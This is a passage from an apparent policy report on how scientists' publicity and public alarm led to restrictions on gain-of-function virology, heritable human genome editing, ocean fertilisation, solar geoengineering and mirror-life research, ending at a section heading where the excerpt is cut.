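The text sets the deadline for the agencies' detailed instructions at 120 days in one place and 180 in another. NIH adopted the shorter deadline, 17 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects NIH had already flagged would stay on hold until its own requirements were ready. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed the instructions as pending. By then the 40 projects, some of which might turn out to be allowed, had been idle for 16 months.

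Some supporters of tighter rules were uneasy about the new policy. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, had cautiously welcomed the executive order in 2025, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He and Gronvall feared that its vague wording would discourage research with almost no risk of causing disease.

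Gronvall went further and said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. She pointed out that researchers do experiments because they often cannot know the results in advance. This is a serious problem for a rule that punishes people for failing to recognise dangerous work, though the requirement to stop and report within 24 hours allows for unexpected results. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research.

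### Why a pause became a prohibition

Fouchier's publicity cannot explain the timing of the ban, which came almost fifteen years after his talk in Malta and followed policies that mostly let the research continue under review. His influence is easier to see in what the rules cover. The seven results in the 2026 policy are nearly the same as the seven that officials listed in March 2012, during the H5N1 controversy, and the Congressional Research Service noted a similar overlap between the executive order and earlier rules. Even the 2012 list was not entirely a response to Fouchier, since the National Research Council had published a similar one in 2004. As Kingdon would have expected, officials used a list that specialists had already written. By 2026, however, a result on the list could lead to a denial of funding instead of the review required in 2012.

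Accidents and the pandemic explain more of the timing. The funding pause came within months of the 2014 accidents, and the White House cited them. COVID-19 prompted the 2024 policy and supplied the main argument for the 2025 order. Officials acted without proof that gain-of-function research had hurt anyone. This complicates the idea that legislators and officials respond to visible harm, because the harm had no visible connection with the research.

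But the pandemic alone cannot explain the ban. The Biden administration faced the same deaths and the same questions about Wuhan and chose wider review. The Trump administration set that policy aside a year later and replaced it with a funding ban in July 2026, although people still disagreed about where the virus came from. The change of president is the most obvious difference between the two decisions.

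Before the pandemic, party alone would have been a poor predictor of policy on this research. A Democratic administration stopped the funding in 2014 and a Republican one restored it in 2017. Britschgi writes that fear of a laboratory accident was once mainstream and that the argument over COVID-19's origins polarised the issue. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had made ending the funding a priority and repeatedly introduced bills for independent oversight, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that members of Congress introduced at least three bills in early 2025 to cut off funding or create an independent board. The White House imposed the ban through executive policy without waiting for those bills. A later president could therefore reverse it as quickly as Trump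 discarded the 2024 policy, whereas repealing a statute would need another vote of Congress.

The pandemic therefore probably made some tightening of the rules likely under either party, and the election result made it a ban. Without the H5N1 controversy, officials might have lacked a familiar name for the research and a decade of rules to build on, but they could still have argued about the Wuhan laboratory.

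### Too much alarm or too little oversight

Many virologists think alarm has damaged their field. In January 2023, 156 of them published a call for "rational discourse" in the journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). They complained that a small, vocal group had mixed up reasonable questions about laboratory safety with uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19, and had turned the public against virology as a whole. The suspension of the tuberculosis and antibody projects fits this complaint, since that research was far removed from the experiments that started the argument. ASM (2026) maintains that existing oversight ensures that trained professionals do the work under strict rules.

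Ebright and other critics blame the weakness of that oversight. They argue that for years the people who funded the research also decided whether it needed stricter review, and rarely decided that it did. Ebright thinks the work is as dangerous in the United States as in China, and in 2025 he worried that the administration would restrict it only abroad. Lipsitch also wanted stronger controls, but he rated the 2024 policy favorably, which suggests that clearer and more open review might have satisfied him without a general ban.

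The critics better explain why the earlier rules did not prevent a ban. In the 1970s most laboratories followed the NIH guidelines, which made a federal statute on recombinant DNA look unnecessary. The 2017 framework could not do the same for virology, because hardly any projects went through it. When politicians asked who had checked the Wuhan experiments, NIH could only answer that its staff had judged a review unnecessary.

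## Heritable genome editing, 2015 to 2026: bans before and after the first edited babies

Many governments banned heritable genome editing before anyone could do it reliably. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to alter the genes of human germline cells. France wrote a prohibition into its civil code in 1994, and Australia and Canada criminalized the practice in 2002 and 2004. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, the treaty to which the cloning protocol belongs, bans modifying the human genome with the aim of changing descendants' genomes. By 2015, 29 states had ratified it.

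In 1982, amid public concern about genetic engineering, the Council's parliamentary assembly called for a right to inherit genes that nobody had artificially changed. The recombinant DNA debate may therefore have contributed to the European bans, but scientists' statements about CRISPR cannot have, because the bans came first. CRISPR dates from 2012, when Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to direct a bacterial enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place.

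*International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, published in November 2014, reports on 14 countries that permitted research on human embryonic stem cells, 13 of which already prohibited genetic modification of the human germline. The exception was the United States, where the FDA controlled clinical trials and NIH restricted germline work. China had prohibited the practice since 2003, but only through health ministry rules with no criminal penalty of their own. Publicity after 2014 could change the law most in these two countries.

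### The calls for restraint in 2015

Early in 2015 biologists heard rumours that a Chinese laboratory had edited human embryos, and in March two groups published warnings within a week of each other. Edward Lanphier and four colleagues published the first in *Nature*. Lanphier ran a gene-editing company and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body. The five asked scientists not to edit human embryos, partly because a public outcry might hinder treatments that edit only a patient's body cells.

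The second warning, in *Science*, had 18 authors, including Doudna and two signatories of the 1974 recombinant DNA letter, Paul Berg and David Baltimore. The 18 strongly discouraged any attempt to make an edited baby while scientists and the public discussed the matter. Unlike Lanphier's group, they wanted laboratory research to continue.

In April Junjiu Huang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the experiment behind the rumours. They had tried to correct the gene for beta thalassaemia, a blood disorder, in 86 embryos that could not have developed into babies because each had an extra set of chromosomes. Of the 54 they tested afterwards, 28 had a cut in the right gene and only four contained the intended new sequence. The team also found unintended changes elsewhere in the genome, which supported the warnings about safety, and concluded that the method was not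 ready for patients.

Scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington that December, chaired by Baltimore. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that a proposed use was appropriate. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of the many statements that organisations published, found that most opposed heritable editing for the time being. Few went as far as a committee of the US National Academies, which tentatively supported it under certain conditions.

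### What the authors of the American rider cited

On 17 June 2015, two months after Huang's paper, the House of Representatives' annual spending bill for the FDA appeared with a new clause, or rider. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, had introduced it. According to FDA Law Blog's *Senate and House Lawmakers Add to FDA’s To-Do List*, the rider barred the agency from using its money to review or approve a trial in which researchers deliberately create an embryo with a heritable genetic change or make such a change in an existing embryo. President Barack Obama signed the final version that December, two weeks after the Washington summit.

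A company that wants to test a treatment on people files an application with the FDA, and the application takes effect after 30 days unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the agency to review applications, some trials might have gone ahead by default. The final text prevents this by treating an application for heritable editing as if the FDA had never received it. The rider also covers privately funded trials, because they too need the FDA's permission. This report calls the rider a moratorium because it lapses unless Congress renews it each year. Congress has renewed it for more than a decade.

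Did the scientists' publicity cause it? The House Appropriations Committee gave its reasons in a single paragraph of its July 2015 report:

- Researchers did not yet understand all the possible side effects of editing an embryo's genes.
- Germline editing might raise "serious and unquantifiable safety and ethical issues".
- The National Academies and other organisations would soon study the risks and hold a broader public discussion.
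- The rider accorded with existing NIH policy.

The committee did not mention Huang's experiment or either of the March warnings, but two of its reasons can be traced to them. The academies had announced their study in May, after the warnings and Huang's paper, and the director of NIH had restated the agency's refusal to fund embryo editing in a public statement about that paper. Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, also described the bill as part of an intense debate that the Chinese team's announcement had started.

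The rider's supporters also had an older, pro-life motive. In December 2015 the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, described the rider in *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* as the only new pro-life item in that year's spending bill. Its vice-president, David Prentice, argued that the rider filled a gap left by the Dickey Amendment, which restricts federal funding but does not bind private companies. In its report, the committee also told the FDA to convene a panel, including experts from faith-based institutions, to examine a coming study of "three-parent" embryos, which contain a donor's mitochondrial DNA.

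The publicity of 2015 therefore probably explains the rider's timing, and possibly its existence, since Congress had left this gap open for 19 years. It explains less about why the sponsors wanted the rider, because they had wanted to protect embryos for decades and the Dickey Amendment gave them a model. Aderholt also had a procedural advantage. He chaired the subcommittee that writes the FDA's budget, so he could put the clause into a bill that Congress had to pass in some form. Supporters of a cloning ban, by contrast, had needed 60 Senate votes for a separate bill and never got them.

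The FDA also interprets the rider as blocking trials of mitochondrial replacement, which creates three-parent embryos and has been legal in Britain since 2015. Kasperson and colleagues' theory of amplified risk predicts that restrictions will spread beyond the technique in the news, but the committee's interest in three-parent embryos suggests that it may have intended the rider to cover them.

### He Jiankui's unveiling

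He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, planned to control how and when his work became public. He hired an American public relations adviser, recorded videos for YouTube and gave interviews to the Associated Press in advance. On 25 November 2018, two days before the second international summit on genome editing opened in Hong Kong, *MIT Technology Review* found his trial documents online and reported the trial. He released the videos within hours. That week a journal published an article he and his colleagues had written proposing ethical principles for such work, which it later retracted.

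He had edited embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the babies had little to gain from the editing. Tests suggested that the edits had produced new versions of the gene whose effects nobody had studied.

Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui. More than 100 Chinese researchers signed a statement that called the experiment crazy, and Baltimore told the summit that scientists had failed to regulate themselves. A few American researchers had known of He's plans, some for many months, and had not alerted the authorities. Private disapproval did not deter him, because he expected fame to outweigh it.

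In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the three had forged ethics documents and acted for fame and profit. Prosecutors had to rely on a general offence because China had no law that specifically made it a crime to create an edited baby.

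A year later, China's legislature made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or animal. Since March 2021, offenders have faced up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. A new civil code had already required research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest, and in 2024 the science ministry issued ethical guidelines that rule out clinical germline editing. Leading Chinese ethicists had called for closer regulation, registration and monitoring in *Nature* in May 2019, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

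China's criminal ban is the easiest restriction on heritable genome editing to trace to publicity. He Jiankui's announcement showed that the country's 2003 rules could not deter a determined scientist, and legislators added prison terms. The announcement did not change officials' view of the practice, since the 2003 rules show that they already disapproved of it. The ban also covers cloned embryos, although He Jiankui had not cloned any.

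In the United States, He's case helped to preserve an existing restriction. A House subcommittee dropped Aderholt's rider from its bill in May 2019, but the full committee restored it by bipartisan agreement on 4 June, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*. Scientific American reported that Aderholt argued there were still "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences". Scientists and ethicists who wanted the rider gone replied that the FDA would review such applications as it does those for other new treatments, but this was hard to argue when the Chinese twins were only a few months old.

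The alarm did not spread to gene editing in general. In 2023 the FDA approved the first CRISPR treatment, which edits the blood cells of patients with sickle cell disease. Lanphier's fear that edited embryos would set back such treatments has so far proved wrong, at least in the United States. Regulators could easily separate the two uses because only edits to embryos are heritable.

### The dispute over the word "moratorium"

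In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Feng Zhang, Charpentier, Berg and 13 others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. They proposed that governments voluntarily allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, judged the use justified and established broad agreement among its own people. They said they did not want a permanent ban.

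Other leading scientists also opposed any immediate use but would not sign the call for a moratorium. Doudna preferred strict regulation because she thought a moratorium would last indefinitely and offer no route to responsible use. Baltimore worried that a firm rule would be hard to reverse as the science changed. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit had earlier likewise judged trials still too risky, but said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

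Doudna's objection does not quite fit the proposal, which had a time limit and a route to approval. It is a better prediction of how a moratorium might work in practice, since Congress kept renewing the American rider, which also had an expiry date. The main difference between the camps was that Lander's group was more worried that talk of a pathway would encourage another He, while their critics were more worried that a temporary rule would never be lifted. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) later weighed a moratorium against binding law and a more flexible "informed adaptive consensus".

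Governments did not adopt the moratorium. In September 2020, an international commission of scientific academies instead published a pathway that would allow limited approval once researchers met a series of conditions. *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing* collects responses from about three dozen experts, who disagreed about the report's omissions and priorities. The World Health Organization published a governance framework in 2021 and recommended reviewing its implementation after three years. According to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, nobody had published such a review by the end of 2025.

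### How many countries prohibit it

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) published the most complete count in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. They looked for legislation, regulations, guidelines, codes and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. They classified each country's rules on laboratory work separately from its rules on starting a pregnancy with a modified embryo.

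| Policy in the 96 countries | Laboratory research | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, no exceptions | 19 | 70 |
| Prohibited, with exceptions | 4 | 5 |
| Explicitly permitted | 11 | 0 |
| Unclear or no policy | 62 | 21 |

Seventy-five countries therefore prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly permitted it. The laboratory figures also appear in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, a statement from the Center for Genetics and Society, which employed two of the survey's authors and has long opposed heritable editing. This connection is a reason to check the survey's classification, although the authors published the legal passages they relied on.

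The count of 75 countries depends on how Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn read the documents. In *Response to Levrier re* (2021), they told a critic that they had classified countries by a close reading of the texts, without speculating about how courts or legislatures might reinterpret them. They also counted a guideline or a treaty as a prohibition, so not all 75 countries have criminal bans. Some of the rules might not survive a challenge in court. In Britain, for example, a judge ruled that the country's embryo law did not cover cloning.

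The survey describes the law in 2020, so it doesn't show how many bans followed the publicity. As a rough minimum, 33 countries had a binding rule before 2015: the 29 that had ratified the Oviedo Convention, plus Germany, Britain, Canada and Australia. The true number was higher, because China, India and Japan, among others, had guidelines. At least two-fifths of the 75 prohibitions therefore predate the calls for restraint, and probably well over half do.

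### Startups and a second call for a moratorium

The next publicity came on 27 May 2025, when three organisations representing companies that develop gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. One was the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) calls for stronger legal prohibitions, no academic or financial rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials. It also warns that premature use could damage the credibility of genomic medicine as a whole.

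The organisations' members had a commercial reason to say so. They sell or develop treatments for body cells, so their cost of restraint in the self-regulation model is close to zero, and a moratorium on editing embryos would protect their reputation. This does not make their safety argument wrong, but their support for a moratorium is weaker evidence than giving up their own work would be.

Several startups announced plans that pointed the other way:

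- Manhattan Genomics, first called Manhattan Project, went public in August 2025. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions", as WYSU (2025) reported. The company planned to begin with mice and move on to primates and human cells.
- Preventive, which the biochemist Lucas Harrington co-founded, says its mission is to find out whether newer editing tools can safely correct severe genetic conditions in future children, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*.
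- Bootstrap Bio has made intelligence part of its pitch. One of its founders said the company was considering trials of gene editing in adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras.

Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) is the source for the details of Bootstrap Bio and also reports that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026. Tie, who was once married to He Jiankui, attributed the closure to conflict between the founders. In its launch statement, Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, called the closure a "constructive conclusion" and promised to work only in the United States, under independent ethical review.

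These announcements differ from Richard Seed's in 1998 because American law already blocked what the companies hoped to do eventually. The companies needed publicity to attract investors and to change the law. Manhattan Genomics said on its website that it was campaigning to revise the rider and the ban on federal money for embryo research. The cryptocurrency executive Brian Armstrong, who later invested in Preventive, pointed to polls that seemed to show public support.

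The official response has been mild so far. On 8 November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Preventive, including the possibility that it would work in the United Arab Emirates. Ten days later the three societies repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing recent news reports. In December Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked the health secretary whether Preventive was following the rules. In *Sen. Cornyn Letter to HHS on Embryonic Gene Editing* (2025), he warned of "designer children" and said some questions should be left to "our Creator, not Silicon Valley elites".

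Harrington replied, in a newspaper report that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted, that Preventive did only laboratory research and had no involvement with patients. If that is accurate, the company was not breaking either of the federal restrictions Cornyn mentioned, because one concerns federal money and the other trials.

In 2026 the House passed a fiscal 2027 spending bill that keeps the prohibition, according to Seed Today's *House approves FY27 agriculture spending bill*. Congress has renewed much the same clause since 2015, so the clause is better evidence of continuity than of change, although FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* suggested that it might be a step towards tighter limits.

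Scientists' opinions may be less settled than the official statements suggest. In an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, a columnist described hearing from researchers who privately favoured a more liberal approach but were mostly too timid to say so publicly. Origin Genomics made its own case openly in September 2026, Stein reported.

### A ban, a time limit or ordinary regulation

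A permanent ban needs a justification beyond safety, because editing could become safer. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, the historian who also criticised Asilomar, thinks the most likely uses are enhancements that parents would accept reluctantly. He gave Undark the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a future child's skin colour. Leaving the choice to each family would not prevent this pressure, because it comes from what other families and society do.

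Supporters of a ban can add that few people need heritable editing. Most couples at risk can have their embryos tested and implant an unaffected one. Editing helps mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease, and a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen such births occur in the United States each year. But the need is greater in some places. The academies' 2020 report suggested that thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa might be certain to pass on sickle cell mutations. A permanent ban would deny these couples editing even if it became safe, although a narrower law could forbid the uses the ban is meant to prevent.

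The strongest argument for a time limit is technical. An edited embryo is often a mosaic, in which some cells carry the intended change and others carry a different one or none. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they may miss a dangerous error in the rest. Newer methods that rewrite DNA without cutting both strands make fewer mistakes, but checking every cell is still difficult.

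Nobody knows how long that will take to solve. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready for clinical use, while the three societies expected the necessary research to take much more than a decade. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) defended a wait of at least ten years, citing safety, lack of medical need and unresolved ethical questions. Hunt leads the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. The rider's history suggests that time alone will not settle the ethics. Hurlbut credits the rider with having "held a line" for discussion, but he thinks scientists are losing interest in that discussion.

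Those who prefer ordinary regulation argue that the FDA could refuse unsafe trials without an order from Congress. For now, no trials would probably go ahead under either approach, because no applicant could meet the agency's standards. The advantage would come later, when companies could ask the agency what evidence it wanted and officials could examine their data. As with cloning, however, the FDA has no mandate to decide moral questions, such as whether parents should be able to choose a taller child, so Congress would have to legislate any limit on such choices.

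A time-limited ban with conditions for ending it, as Lander's group proposed, fits the evidence best. It accounts for the unsolved technical problem without assuming that the problem is permanent, and it gives legislators a date by which to decide which uses to forbid. None of the three options would stop a company from moving to a country with weaker rules. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and said it could probably be done within 12 to 24 months with enough money. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for standards backed by credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). The Oviedo Convention is the nearest existing model, but it binds only the countries that have ratified it, which do not include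 the United States, China or the United Arab Emirates.

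## Ocean fertilisation, solar geoengineering and mirror life: three comparison cases

In the four main cases, bans came most easily where few people would lose by them, but virology lost federal money for its riskiest experiments even though it had plenty of defenders. This section checks that pattern against three smaller disputes. Companies started the disputes over ocean fertilisation and solar geoengineering by announcing or carrying out experiments, while scientists started the one over mirror life by warning about organisms that did not yet exist.

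### Planktos and the ocean treaties

Plankton in some parts of the ocean are short of iron. Adding iron makes them multiply and take up carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon sinks when they die. Oceanographers had tried this in about a dozen small experiments since 1993, but Planktos, a carbon-offset company, wanted to do it commercially. In June 2007 it was about to put 100 tons of iron particles into 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands, according to ETC Group's *Planktos’s commercial ocean iron fertilization carbon-trading gambit* (2007).

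Geoengineering Monitor's *Company plans ‘eco’ iron dump off Galapagos* (2007) reported that Planktos's chief executive thought the scrutiny unwarranted because the amounts of iron were minuscule. Opponents were more worried about who would have authority over the project. World Wildlife Fund's *WWF condemns Planktos Inc iron seeding plan in the Galapagos* (2007) pointed out that Planktos planned to use ships that neither flew the American flag nor sailed from American ports, so US dumping rules would not apply. That left international treaties as the obvious way to regulate the project.

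Governments regulate the dumping of waste at sea through the London Convention and a stricter, newer agreement, the London Protocol. Their scientific advisers discussed Planktos's plan at a meeting that June and concluded that too little was known "to justify large-scale operations", in a statement that the London Convention (2008) later reprinted. ETC Group wrote that news of the plan had triggered the statement. The group campaigns against geoengineering and may overstate such links, but the advisers' discussion of the plan supports its claim. AFP's *World body warns over ocean 'fertilisation' to fix climate change* (2007) reported that in November the member governments endorsed the statement and declared that they had authority over such experiments.

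Two decisions followed in 2008, neither of them legally binding. In May the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until it had an adequate scientific basis, except for small studies in coastal waters. Oceanographers objected to the coastal limit because the waters that lack iron are mostly in the open sea. In October the parties to the London agreements resolved that governments should allow fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, without restricting it to coastal waters.

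Planktos, short of money, had already suspended its plans in February 2008. It blamed a campaign by opponents of carbon offsets. The company had few allies, while the researchers had professional bodies that spoke up for them. The outcome also favoured the researchers, with commercial work discouraged and research still possible.

The company's former chief executive, Russ George, was also involved in a release in 2012. That July, a company owned by the village of Old Massett, on the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, put roughly 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific, hoping to revive the salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. The public learned of the release in October, when *The Guardian* reported it.

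In October 2013, the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the 2008 rule binding. Under it, governments could license ocean fertilisation only as research, and could later extend the amendment to other kinds of marine geoengineering. The Haida Gwaii release probably helped the parties reach agreement, but it cannot have given them the idea, because they had been discussing binding options since 2008. The amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the more than fifty parties have accepted it, and by 2025 only a handful had.

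Planktos's publicity had a quick and traceable effect on policy, but it produced only two non-binding decisions and an amendment that had not come into force. Governments had unanimously disapproved of ocean fertilisation but were slow to ratify a rule against it, perhaps because almost nobody was still trying to do it.

### Make Sunsets in Mexico

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, usually with sulphur particles high in the atmosphere. Make Sunsets, a two-man American start-up, said it had flown two balloons in 2022 and announced at least three more flights for January 2023, each carrying between 10 and 500 grams of material, according to Biermann (2023), a political scientist who campaigns against the technology. The first flights took off from Mexico's Baja California peninsula. The company sold "cooling credits" modelled on carbon credits, as a Mexican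 environment official explained in Avila's *Geoingeniería Climática*.

The amounts were far too small to affect the climate. The company could not say what the flights had achieved, because it had neither monitored the balloons nor recovered them. Mexico's environment ministry, Semarnat, and its science council, Conacyt, mentioned this on 13 January 2023 when announcing that they would prohibit such experiments. Semarnat's *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023) complained that the company had given no notice and not asked the government or nearby communities for consent. ETC Group's *Mexico sets a global precautionary example by stopping solar geoengineering experiments* (2023) added that the company had no permits or licence to do business in the country.

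The Mexican government named Make Sunsets and acted within weeks of the first press reports, which is among the clearest links between publicity and an official response in any of the seven fields. Its announcement also cited a 2010 "moratorium" under the biodiversity convention. SRM360 calls that description misleading, because the decision was only an invitation and exempted small, controlled experiments, but it was still useful to Mexican officials. The 2010 decision had extended the convention's 2008 decision on ocean fertilisation to other kinds of geoengineering, so the reaction to Planktos helped supply an argument against Make Sunsets fifteen years later.

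Whether Mexico ever enacted a ban is much less clear. In January the government promised a "strategy to prohibit" the practice, but Changemakr's *Mexico plans to ban solar geoengineering after rogue experiment* noted that the announcement contained no more specific actions. Four days later, members of the governing party in the Chamber of Deputies endorsed the prohibition, according to Hoja de Ruta's *Se Suma La Coordinación Temática De Medio Ambiente Y Recursos Naturales* (2023). At a public forum on 20 April, the agencies repeated that they would not allow experiments. They were still studying the legal framework to decide what rules they needed, according to Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023). Two years later, SRM360 still found it unclear whether the government had carried out its plan.

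The announcement still led Make Sunsets to halt its Mexican flights until it could work with officials, as de la Garza (2023) reported in *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause*. The company soon began launching balloons from Nevada instead. The announcement did not stop desk research. In 2024 Mexico's national university accepted foreign money for two studies of how solar geoengineering might affect the country's biodiversity and heat waves, which Ribeiro (2024) complained about in *UNAM y la geoingeniería*.

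Researchers had little reason to defend Make Sunsets, since they had no share in its business and feared for the reputation of their own work. Some hoped the incident would lead more countries to write clear rules for research, according to *What Mexico’s planned geoengineering restrictions mean for the future of the field* (Temple, 2023).

### Harvard's cancelled experiment

The physicist David Keith, the chemist Frank Keutsch and their colleagues at Harvard University had spent years preparing an experiment called SCoPEx, in which they would release up to about two kilograms of material from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how the particles behaved. Harvard set up an independent advisory committee for the project in 2019. The team planned a first flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden for the summer of 2021, only to test the equipment, without releasing particles.

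The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them, and Swedish environmental groups joined the objection. In March 2021 the committee advised the team to postpone the flight until it had consulted the Swedish public. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

Harvard's openness gave opponents time to organise, and the group never released anything. Make Sunsets launched without asking anyone, so a scientist who cared only about getting a balloon into the air might prefer to skip review. But Mexico's response was aimed at everyone who might want to experiment there, whereas Sweden did not announce a ban and Harvard's scientists lost only one experiment. Two cases in two countries cannot show that review made the difference, because Mexico was also reacting to a foreign company that sold credits for a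 release it had made without permission, while Sweden had no release to react to.

The distinction also matters less to opponents than to scientists. People who reject the whole technology hold careful researchers partly responsible for the careless ones. A Colombian column, Sur's *Colapso climático y geoingeniería*, treats the two as parts of one story and says that the company based its flights on Keith's work.

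### The American state bans

Make Sunsets may seem the obvious cause of the wave of American bills against geoengineering. According to SRM360, lawmakers in 37 states and in Congress proposed bans between 2023 and late July 2026. Tennessee passed one in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law makes it a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, to release substances into the air to alter the weather or the amount of sunlight.

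The company cannot have started the campaign, because state legislators were considering such bills in the mid-2010s, years before it existed. SRM360 finds that the bills all use language tied to "chemtrails", the belief that the white trails behind aircraft are secretly sprayed chemicals, and that networks of conservative activists seem to promote the bills. The preamble to Tennessee's bill, for example, warned that the federal government, or others acting for it, might be dispersing chemicals over the state, and did not mention balloons or start-ups.

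The number of bills rose after Make Sunsets became famous, so the company may have contributed by giving sponsors a real example to point to. The growth of the conspiracy theory and the example of Tennessee could also explain the rise. If Make Sunsets had been the main cause, we would expect narrower bills about private companies that sell credits. Instead, the bills cover all outdoor releases, and Florida's law even applies to cloud seeding, an old technique for producing rain.

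Few people in these states stood to lose anything from the bans. SRM360 points out that the bans mostly forbid releases that were not happening, so they have had little practical effect. That made them easy to vote for, much as with cloning. It also means that legislators were responding to a fear that scientists' announcements had not created and that scientists would have found hard to calm.

### A warning about mirror life

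Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each molecule. It could not evolve from existing life, so someone would have to build it.

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes John Glass, a participant, saying that everybody thought the idea was cool. That year the foundation awarded grants to the University of California, San Diego and Yale, two grants worth nearly $4 million together, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Chinese and German funders also supported work on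 mirror biology. Glass later said that the meeting had included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists.

Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist from outside the group, raised the alarm. He had a grant from the charity Open Philanthropy to study biological risks, and he began to worry that a mirror bacterium could cause infections that nothing would stop. In February 2022 he described the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman took the problem to immunologists and ecologists, who did not reassure him. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the hypothesis, including several scientists who had themselves worked towards mirror cells. This larger group briefed the White House, the National Institutes of Health, the United Nations and the British government before publishing.

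The warning appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with 38 authors. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argue as follows:

- Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not notice a mirror bacterium or respond to it properly.
- Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it.
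- It could still grow, because some nutrients have no handedness and are common in nature and inside animals.
- Built-in safeguards would not be enough, since anyone who had the bacterium could engineer them away.

They thought mirror life was at least a decade away and admitted that their analysis was uncertain. They still recommended that no one be allowed to do research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which resist breakdown in the body and may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

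Even the scientists' sympathisers disagreed over whether the mirror-life proposal was a ban. Evans (2025) wrote that the scientists had called for a ban on work in their own field, while Axios corrected its story, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024), to say "a halt (not a ban)". The proposal has no end date but would lapse if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe, so it falls between a ban and a moratorium.

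### Meetings, and the quarrel over ribosomes

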